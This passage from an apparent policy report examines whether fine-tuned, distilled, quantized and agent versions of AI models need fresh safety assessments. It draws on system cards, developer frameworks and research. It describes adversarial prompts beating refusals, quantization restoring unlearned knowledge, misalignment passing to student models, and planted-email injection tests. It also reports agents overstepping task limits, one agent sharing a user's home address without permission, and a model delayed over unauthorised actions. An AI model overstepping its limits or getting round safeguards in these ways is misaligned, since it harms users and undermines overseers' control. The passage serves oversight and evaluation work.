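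These checks test for bad behavior, and the guide describes no test of whether a customer's model has become better at virology or hacking. According to the guide, OpenAI offers fine-tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family, which it launched without a system card, so customers had no card showing what the original assessment covered.

The check can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that the same dataset and settings that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. The thread is only one complaint, but it is a good reason for a company to record which version of the check each model passed.

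On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft screens the customer's fine-tuning data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. This test is essential because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024) listed Google and Anthropic among the companies that offered customer fine-tuning or had announced plans to. Under Google's framework, a customer's fine-tuned version of Gemini would seem to count as the same model, since its basic abilities come from the same original training run. But it is unclear whether a customer's training would trigger Google's check on later versions. The question in Anthropic's 2025 policy about safeguards inside partners' products is the right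 one to ask about a version of Claude that customers fine-tune through a cloud company. Under Anthropic's current policy, starting to offer this fine-tuning for an existing model might not require a separate analysis before the next Risk Report.

### One service, thousands of models

A company can assess its fine-tuning service once, or it can assess every model customers make with it. To assess the service, testers act as the most hostile and skilled customer they can imagine, within the limits the service sets on data and training methods. If they try hard enough and their best version of Larch scores 47, that result covers the capabilities of all 2,000 models customers later make. The company has to repeat the assessment when it changes the service, for example by adding reinforcement fine-tuning to a service that had only let customers train on example answers.

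The result does not show which of the 2,000 models have lost their refusals. If one honest customer in 50 accidentally weakens a model's refusals, 40 models are affected, and the only way to find them is to check each model. As long as the service's worst case stays below the threshold, the check needs to cover only behavior, so it can be short and automated.

If the testers had reached 53 instead, the company would also have to test each customer's model on the 100 laboratory questions or restrict who may use the service. A behavior check alone would no longer be enough, because a model could pass all 13 of OpenAI's categories and still have gained the skill the company was worried about.

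OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. The fine-tuned models they have already made will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI scheduled the retirement of fine-tuned versions of o4-mini for 23 October 2026. It cannot retire the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded.

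## Distilled, quantized and smaller versions

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous than the version its developer assessed, but a smaller copy seems not to carry this risk. Larch scored 40 in March, below the threshold of 50. Larch Mini was trained on Larch's answers, so it should be no more capable than Larch. By this argument, if Larch was safe to sell, Larch Mini is too, and the company can republish the March results without testing Larch Mini.

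This works if the company judged Larch safe because it lacked dangerous abilities, and then did nothing to the copy except shrink it. Companies often do more, such as giving the copy training the parent never had or selling it with different safeguards. Compression can also damage a model's refusals more than its skills, and a low price lets someone misusing the model run it many more times.

Further training is the simplest way for a copy to outscore the original model. Suppose Larch Mini scores 35 after distillation alone. The company wants a cheap assistant for biologists, so it adds reinforcement learning on laboratory tasks, which raises the score to 47. Larch Mini is now 7 points above Larch and 3 below the threshold, and the March tests don't cover it.

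### What passes from teacher to student

A company that checks the training data can still fail to control what a student model learns. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterward.

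The same thing happened when the teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Although the researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the student gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same or very similar weights. A model from a different family did not acquire GPT-4.1 nano's preferences when trained on numbers that GPT-4.1 nano generated. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

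Larch Mini has entirely new weights, so it is probably less exposed than a version of Larch retrained on Larch's own outputs. Most of these experiments concerned preferences and behavior rather than dangerous skills. But in one test on a small image classifier, a student learned to recognise more than half of a set of handwritten digits without training on digits. A company that relies on filtering dangerous material out of a student's training data should therefore test the student as well.

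### What quantization changes

Quantization involves no new training data, and moderate quantization often does little harm. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) compared compressed and original versions of three models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models stored with 4 bits per weight largely behaved like the originals, but those stored with 3 bits behaved significantly worse. Ordinary benchmark scores did not reveal all of the damage, so a company that checks only whether a quantized model still performs its task well could miss a loss of safety.

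Quantization can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. "Unlearning" is further training meant to make a model forget something, such as how to grow a dangerous virus. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested unlearning methods designed to leave a model's other abilities intact. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% after 4-bit quantization.

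This happens because these methods change each weight only slightly. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, and quantization then rounds it to the nearest tenth. Both values become 0.4, which erases the change. This is an exception to the rule that a copy can do no more than its parent. If Larch had scored below 50 only because of unlearning, its quantized version would need a new biology test, even though nobody had trained it further.

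### The footnote in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework generally relies on the parent model's assessment for models derived from it. Under footnote 6, models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent found to be below High capability "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

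The footnote waives safety measures but not assessment, so a distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain still falls under the framework's rule on testing. The footnote also requires someone to have determined that the parent model was below High. If Larch Mini is not tested, no one has made that determination about it, so on a strict reading a quantized version of Larch Mini would not qualify for the waiver.

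The footnote exempts a copy regardless of how far below High its parent scored. A copy of a model that scored 49 gets the same exemption as a copy of one that scored 20, even though it needs only a tiny gain to cross the threshold.

When OpenAI published the footnote in April 2025, it had not rated any model High under the new framework, so the exemption could apply to copies of its whole range. Its leading models are now High in biology and above High in cybersecurity. For a copy of one of those models, the footnote offers no exemption, but it does not supply a rule either. OpenAI could reasonably do any of three things:

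| Treatment of the copy | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give it the parent's rating and safeguards | No tests needed to establish the rating | The safeguards may work less well on the copy |
| Test it and give it its own rating | The safeguards match the danger | A poor test could justify weaker safeguards |
| Rely on the parent's Safeguards Report | Little extra work | The report may describe a different product |

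The framework's general rule suggests the last of these, because it requires new tests only where an existing Safeguards Report does not address the risks. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones. That is reasonable if the copy runs behind the same filters and monitors and someone has checked that these work on the copy.

The safest default would be to give a copy its parent's rating until tests show otherwise, but applying the parent's safeguards to the copy could be expensive. For example, a monitor that costs one cent per task would add 10% to the cost of a ten-cent task on the parent and 67% to the cost of a 1.5-cent task on the copy. A company therefore has the strongest financial reason to drop a safeguard on its cheapest models.

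### How developers rated their small models

OpenAI and Anthropic have rated many of their smaller models separately. Each row below compares a smaller model with a larger one, which is not necessarily the model it was derived from.

| Smaller model | Its rating | Larger model | Its rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium overall, including Medium for autonomy | o1 | Medium overall, but Low for autonomy |
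| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | ASL-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, 2026 | High for biology and cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, September 2026 | High for biology and cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra | High for biology, Critical for cybersecurity |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, November 2026 | High for biology, Critical for cybersecurity | GPT-6.2 Astra | The same, plus High for AI self-improvement |

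o3-mini was OpenAI's first model to reach Medium for autonomy, mainly because it was better at coding and research engineering. It was not a copy of o1, so this does not refute the argument from the parent, but it does show that a small, cheap model can have a higher rating than a larger one already on sale.

Haiku 4.5 is the best example of a small model receiving a lower rating. Anthropic tested it, found only limited risk that it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and released it under ASL-2, a lighter set of protections than ASL-3, which Anthropic applied to Sonnet 4.5.

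By 2026, OpenAI rated even its cheapest models High in ability. It gave all three GPT-5.6 models that rating in biology and cybersecurity, and adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient model in its family. Luna scored 49.1% on virology troubleshooting, above the 31% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. It also passed the level for High on one of the other three biology tests.

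OpenAI skipped the further biology tests for Critical on Luna because Luna had scored below an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test for High, and GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical levels. This assumes that a model's results on the easier tests predict its results on the harder ones, which is only roughly true. GPT-6 Sol scored slightly higher than the stronger Astra on two of the four Critical tests. But no model passed any of the four thresholds, so skipping the tests for Luna was probably reasonable.

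OpenAI has also reported on later changes to these models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update to both models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the family. This is a clear improvement on its reporting for GPT-4.1, which had no system card.

### GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra

GPT-6.2 Sol is the strongest recent reason to doubt that a cheaper model is a safer one. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, found in November 2026 that Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI had released Astra, its first Critical model, eleven weeks earlier.

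OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, but only Astra reached High for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI described the two as the most capable models it had released for cybersecurity tasks and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet to both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work".

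A model's name is a poor guide to its risk rating. Sol was the leading model in the GPT-5.6 family. In September, GPT-6 Sol was the cheaper alternative to Astra and was rated below Critical. By mid-November, eight weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol was rated Critical, so anyone still relying on September's rating for "Sol" would have been wrong.

OpenAI did not say whether it distilled Sol from Astra. It wrote only that it had used the same types of data and training for GPT-6 Sol and Luna as for Astra, which could describe distillation or a separate training run. For cybersecurity and biology, the answer makes no difference to footnote 6. If OpenAI did not derive Sol from an assessed model, the footnote does not apply, and if it derived Sol from Astra, Astra was already at High or above.

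For AI self-improvement, whether the exemption applies depends on the parent model. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released with a High rating in that field. The exemption could still apply there to a model distilled from GPT-6 Astra, but not to one distilled from GPT-6.2 Astra.

There is less outside evidence on GPT-6.2 Sol than on the larger GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested both Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, with cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in. The tests did not include GPT-6.2 Sol, although it is also Critical and costs much less to run. Testing it would have shown how much of this ability an attacker can now get at the lower price.

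### Cheaper attempts and weaker refusals

A much weaker model can be as dangerous as its parent if it is cheap enough. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, lists Sol at a quarter of Astra's price per token. On a private test of writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Astra's best success rate was 31.5%, GPT-6 Sol's was 5.5% and Luna's was zero. Suppose a model with a 5.5% chance of success costs 15% as much per attempt as one with a 31.5% chance. The price of one attempt with the stronger model then buys almost seven with the weaker one, which together have about a 31% chance of at least one success.

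This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it gives the worst case. If the weaker model solves the same few easy problems each time and never solves the rest, repeated attempts add nothing. Testers can check for this by running each problem many times and counting how many the model solves at least once, which a single average score doesn't show.

Refusals differ between siblings too. OpenAI tested the three GPT-6 models without the filters that surround them in its products:

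| Share of responses that were safe | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests, standard test | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Severe biology requests, adversarial prompts | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| High-risk biology requests, adversarial prompts | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Cybersecurity requests, adversarial prompts | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Astra, Sol and Luna score almost the same on the standard test. When an attacker model wrote the prompts, severe biology attacks succeeded about ten times as often against Sol as against Astra, and 15 times as often against Luna. A company that checked only the standard test would have concluded that Astra's refusals carried over to the other two models. OpenAI also cautioned that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing legitimate requests as well as harmful ones.

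The models may differ in ways other than size, so these results do not show that shrinking a model weakens its refusals. Smaller models can be much safer than older large ones. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 10.3% of the same severe biology attacks, though the attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier models.

The safeguards also differed. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the safeguards built for GPT-5.6, while Astra got new monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever it used tools. This fits Sol and Luna's lower cyber rating, but it means Astra's Safeguards Report could not simply substitute for theirs.

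### Distillation by outsiders

Someone outside the company that developed a model can also distill it by collecting enough of its answers. The original developer does not release this derivative, cannot test it before launch and may never learn that it exists. Developers' frameworks govern their own models, so none can require an assessment of this one.

The outsider also decides whether the student model refuses any requests. Subliminal learning is less of a concern here because the student usually starts from different weights, but it can still learn skills that are visible in the teacher's answers.

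A developer can make the copying harder but cannot rule it out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, treats such copying as a safety problem and describes protections for individual responses and efforts to detect coordinated campaigns. It emphasizes hiding the model's exact reasoning on cybersecurity, which would be valuable training material. For a model rated Critical, the Safeguards Report should list this copying as a way harm could occur, because the copy will not have the original's safeguards.

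## Judging a launch from public documents

An outsider who wants to know whether a launch needed a new assessment, and whether the company carried one out, usually has only public documents to go on. A careful reading takes five steps:

1. Identify the model inside the product and find the latest report on it.
2. List what has changed since that report, including weights, tools, computing time, inputs and outputs, users and safeguards.
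3. Apply the developer's framework and the law as they stood on the launch date.
4. Look for a report on the change, or a stated reason for having none, in appendices, change logs and launch posts as well as in separate system cards.
5. Compare the dates of the tests, the report and the launch.

There are four possible findings, and different parts of one launch can get different ones:

| Finding | Evidence for it |
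|---|---|
| Not required | The rule leaves out the change, or the developer gives a reason that readers can check |
| Required and done | A report published by the launch date describes tests of the changed version |
| Done but unpublished | The developer states that it ran tests but gives no results |
| Impossible to tell | The rule depends on a private judgment, and a search finds neither a report nor a reason |

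Deep Research's assessment was "done but unpublished" for the first three weeks after launch. Public documents alone can rarely show that a company skipped a required assessment, because failing to find a test does not prove that none took place. Showing this usually takes an admission, like Anthropic's about its three-day delay, or a regulator with the right to see the company's documents, as in the European Commission's case over Grok on X.

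### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale since early September. The day before the launch, OpenAI had held back a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and researchers were worried about unauthorised actions. Someone who confused the two names would wrongly think that Dots ran on the delayed model.

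The report is an appendix to the Astra card, so a search for a system card with "Dots" in the title could easily miss it. OpenAI added the appendix on launch day, according to the last of six September entries in the card's change log. A copy of the card saved in mid-September would not contain it.

The weights were those of an assessed model, so the changes were in the system. Dots can work without being asked, delegate to other agents and keep going for as long as a new time-budget setting allows. OpenAI tested these features directly:

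| Test of Dots | Result |
|---|---|
| 16,600 malicious emails mixed into 100 simulated inboxes | No successful attacks |
| Permissions or scope of a task changed partway through | Handled correctly in 45 of 49 cases |
| Keeping to the limits of a task after five other tasks | Moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples |
| The same after ten other tasks | Moderate overstepping in 19.7% of samples |
| Blocking high-risk cyber activity | 87.5%, against 85% in Codex |

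The overstepping results are the best argument for testing the product as well as the model. Doubling the number of tasks in between roughly doubled the rate of overstepping, and a dot that works for months will do far more than ten tasks. OpenAI found no severe breaches in these tests. Human testers also found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios, but acknowledged that some known vulnerabilities remained.

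For capabilities, OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings of High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity and reported no new tests. The cybersecurity rating was already at the maximum, but biology could still have risen to Critical. The appendix has no entry for AI self-improvement, where Astra was below High. New tests were probably not required. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use the best available scaffolds, so Astra's results may already cover an agent like this. OpenAI came close to giving that reason when it wrote that persistence and multi-agent setups "are not new". Readers could have checked this if OpenAI had added a sentence naming the scaffolds used in Astra's tests.

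The finding for safeguards is "required and done". OpenAI prepared an internal Safeguards Report and published a summary. Its Safety Advisory Group used the report in making a recommendation before the launch. The finding is less clear for internal use before the launch. OpenAI tested one safeguard on 5,000 requests from employees' own dots, so staff were already using the product. The framework also covers significant agents that only staff use, but the appendix gives no start date for that use and describes no assessment made before it began.

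### Two later changes to Dots

In early November OpenAI added GPT-6.1 Terra to the models behind Dots. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reported that Dots would automatically choose a model for each job and could switch models within a task.

OpenAI had reported on Terra as a model in an addendum to the Astra card. The September appendix cannot show how Terra behaves inside Dots, because OpenAI wrote it for Astra and included only one other model, GPT-6 Sol, as a comparison in one test. Terra might be easier than Astra to mislead with a planted email. Switching models mid-task also creates a new way to fail, because the second model has to respect limits the user gave the first. An outsider should therefore look in Terra's addendum, or in a later entry in the Astra card's change log, for tests of Terra in Dots or a reason for leaving them out. If those documents contain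 neither, the finding for this change is "impossible to tell".

On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, December 2026). Wider access alone probably did not require new capability tests, because OpenAI had already released Astra broadly with the safeguards for its ratings.

But wider access does change how reassuring the old results are. Even if every malicious email counts as an independent trial, no successes in 16,600 is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.018%. If a million users each received one such email a week, that rate would mean about 180 successful attacks a week. A mass launch may therefore need a larger test, even if the old result was good enough for a small group of subscribers.

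### Meta's Muse agent

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, three weeks before Dots. Muse works on a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser and acts across the apps a person uses, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Even the first step of the procedure is harder here, because Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the agent as built on Meta's "latest generation of models", which does not identify a version. The most likely candidate is Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had released six days earlier.

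IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 multimodal reasoning* (2026) gives the release dates of the four numbered versions. A web search for a safety report on version 1.3 found reports only on the original Muse Spark, version 1.1 and a variant called Contemplating.

| Release in 2026 | Report among the search results | Deployment it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark, 8 April | Yes | The Meta AI assistant |
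| Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July | Yes | Meta AI, and outside developers using tools |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | No | |
| Muse Spark 1.3, 2 September | No | |

The last column matters because Meta limited its conclusions to particular deployments. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for the model's use within Meta AI. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also covered developer access, including tool calling. Neither report's conclusion clearly covers an agent that has its own computer and works for long periods without supervision.

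The model had changed too. Meta said that version 1.3 was significantly better at coding and agentic tasks, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the improvements would help with personal agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). The new product uses these skills, so the improvement is a good reason to repeat at least the cybersecurity tests.

Whether Meta's own rules required this depends on the framework in force in September. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a significantly updated policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, on 8 April. METR's December 2025 comparison of frameworks describes the older policy, so using it to judge the Muse launch would mean applying the wrong policy.

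The model reports that the search found do not show whether Meta reassessed version 1.3 or tested it as an agent. Meta refers readers to a separate page, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, which could settle part of the question if it names the model version and gives dated results, but not if it only describes the protections.

TechSpot reported that Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited them over. No biology or hacking test would have predicted this early failure, which suggests that product tests for sharing private information matter. OpenAI's tests for Dots included attempts to share private information with people who should not have it, but passing such tests does not guarantee that Dots will never make the same mistake.

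### The wider record

Dots are unusually well documented for an agent product. For most of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index, an outsider following the five steps would have found nothing at the fourth step. Those 30 are widely used agents, not a random sample, and smaller companies' products are probably no better documented.

The AI Agent Index uses public documents to fill in the same set of fields for each product. Its entry for ChatGPT agent, for example, covers the risks tested, the results, outside testing and known incidents, with links to the originals and to archived copies. The archived copies are valuable because developers revise their pages. Where the researchers found nothing, they wrote "None found", which is the right wording for a failed search.

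The Index's entries are only a starting point for judging a launch. The ChatGPT agent entry lists SecureBio under outside testing but omits the UK's AISI, which also tested the product's safeguards. The Index also predates Dots and Muse.

Scorecards of developers' policies measure what companies have promised. A company that scored well in the 2025 study of twelve safety frameworks could still skip a test after an update. The website AI Safety Claims Analysis comes closer to checking what companies do, because it examines their dangerous-capability tests and how they plan to respond to the results. Its page *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, added within about a week of the launch, concluded that the agent performed much like o3 on those tests. An outsider could reach that judgment so quickly because OpenAI had published a system card.

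### Whether every change needs a public report

Developers have good reasons not to publish a full report on every change. The same experts often have to run the tests and write them up, so a report on a trivial update takes time away from testing a dangerous one. Waiting for a report can also delay a useful fix. If a new product runs behind safeguards that the company has already tested, describing them again adds little. A long series of documents announcing no change would also make the important ones easier to miss. Full reports can also contain details that could help attackers, which is partly why OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Reports internal.

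Critics reply that outsiders cannot check a judgment the company never publishes, or correct it if it is wrong. The people who decide that a change is minor usually want to launch it. If the company publishes nothing, outsiders also cannot tell whether it tested carefully, tested badly or forgot to test.

The two sides are partly arguing about different documents. The developers' reasons are arguments against publishing a full system card for each update, whereas Mowshowitz's complaint about GPT-4.1 was that OpenAI had not published even one sentence. Cost and speed are poor reasons for leaving out a sentence that summarises a decision the company has already made.

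A short note is useful only if it gives a reason that readers can check. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it wrote only that the launch had not triggered further Preparedness tests. OpenAI gave a much better reason for skipping some of GPT-6 Luna's biology tests, because it compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores readers can look up.

For Larch's August update, a good note might read: "We retrained Larch on 10 August to change its tone. A version that rarely refuses scored 41 on our biology test, compared with 40 in March and a threshold of 50. We reran the refusal tests but did not repeat the expert trials." This would not help an attacker, and it would give a critic enough information to object that the company should have tested the model's hacking ability too.

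Larger changes need more than a note, but not always a full system card. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers a version with stronger reasoning. Meta repeated the tests most relevant to that change, kept the existing safeguards and published the results. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a life sciences model and has sections on eight biology tests. In a shorter report, a company can leave out the test that would have shown a problem. Listing the skipped tests would help.

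A note or short report doesn't prove that the company told the truth, so some decisions also need an outside check. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work inside the company as independent assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI could extend the arrangement to decisions about changed models, which would let the assessors read reasons for those decisions that are too sensitive to publish.

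Assessors would not need to read every decision that a change needs no new assessment. Suppose Larch's company makes 50 such decisions in a year, and five are wrong. An assessor who examines ten at random has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five, and examining 20 raises the chance to about 93%. Sampling works only if the company logs every change, including those that nobody thought needed a decision, such as a rewritten system prompt.
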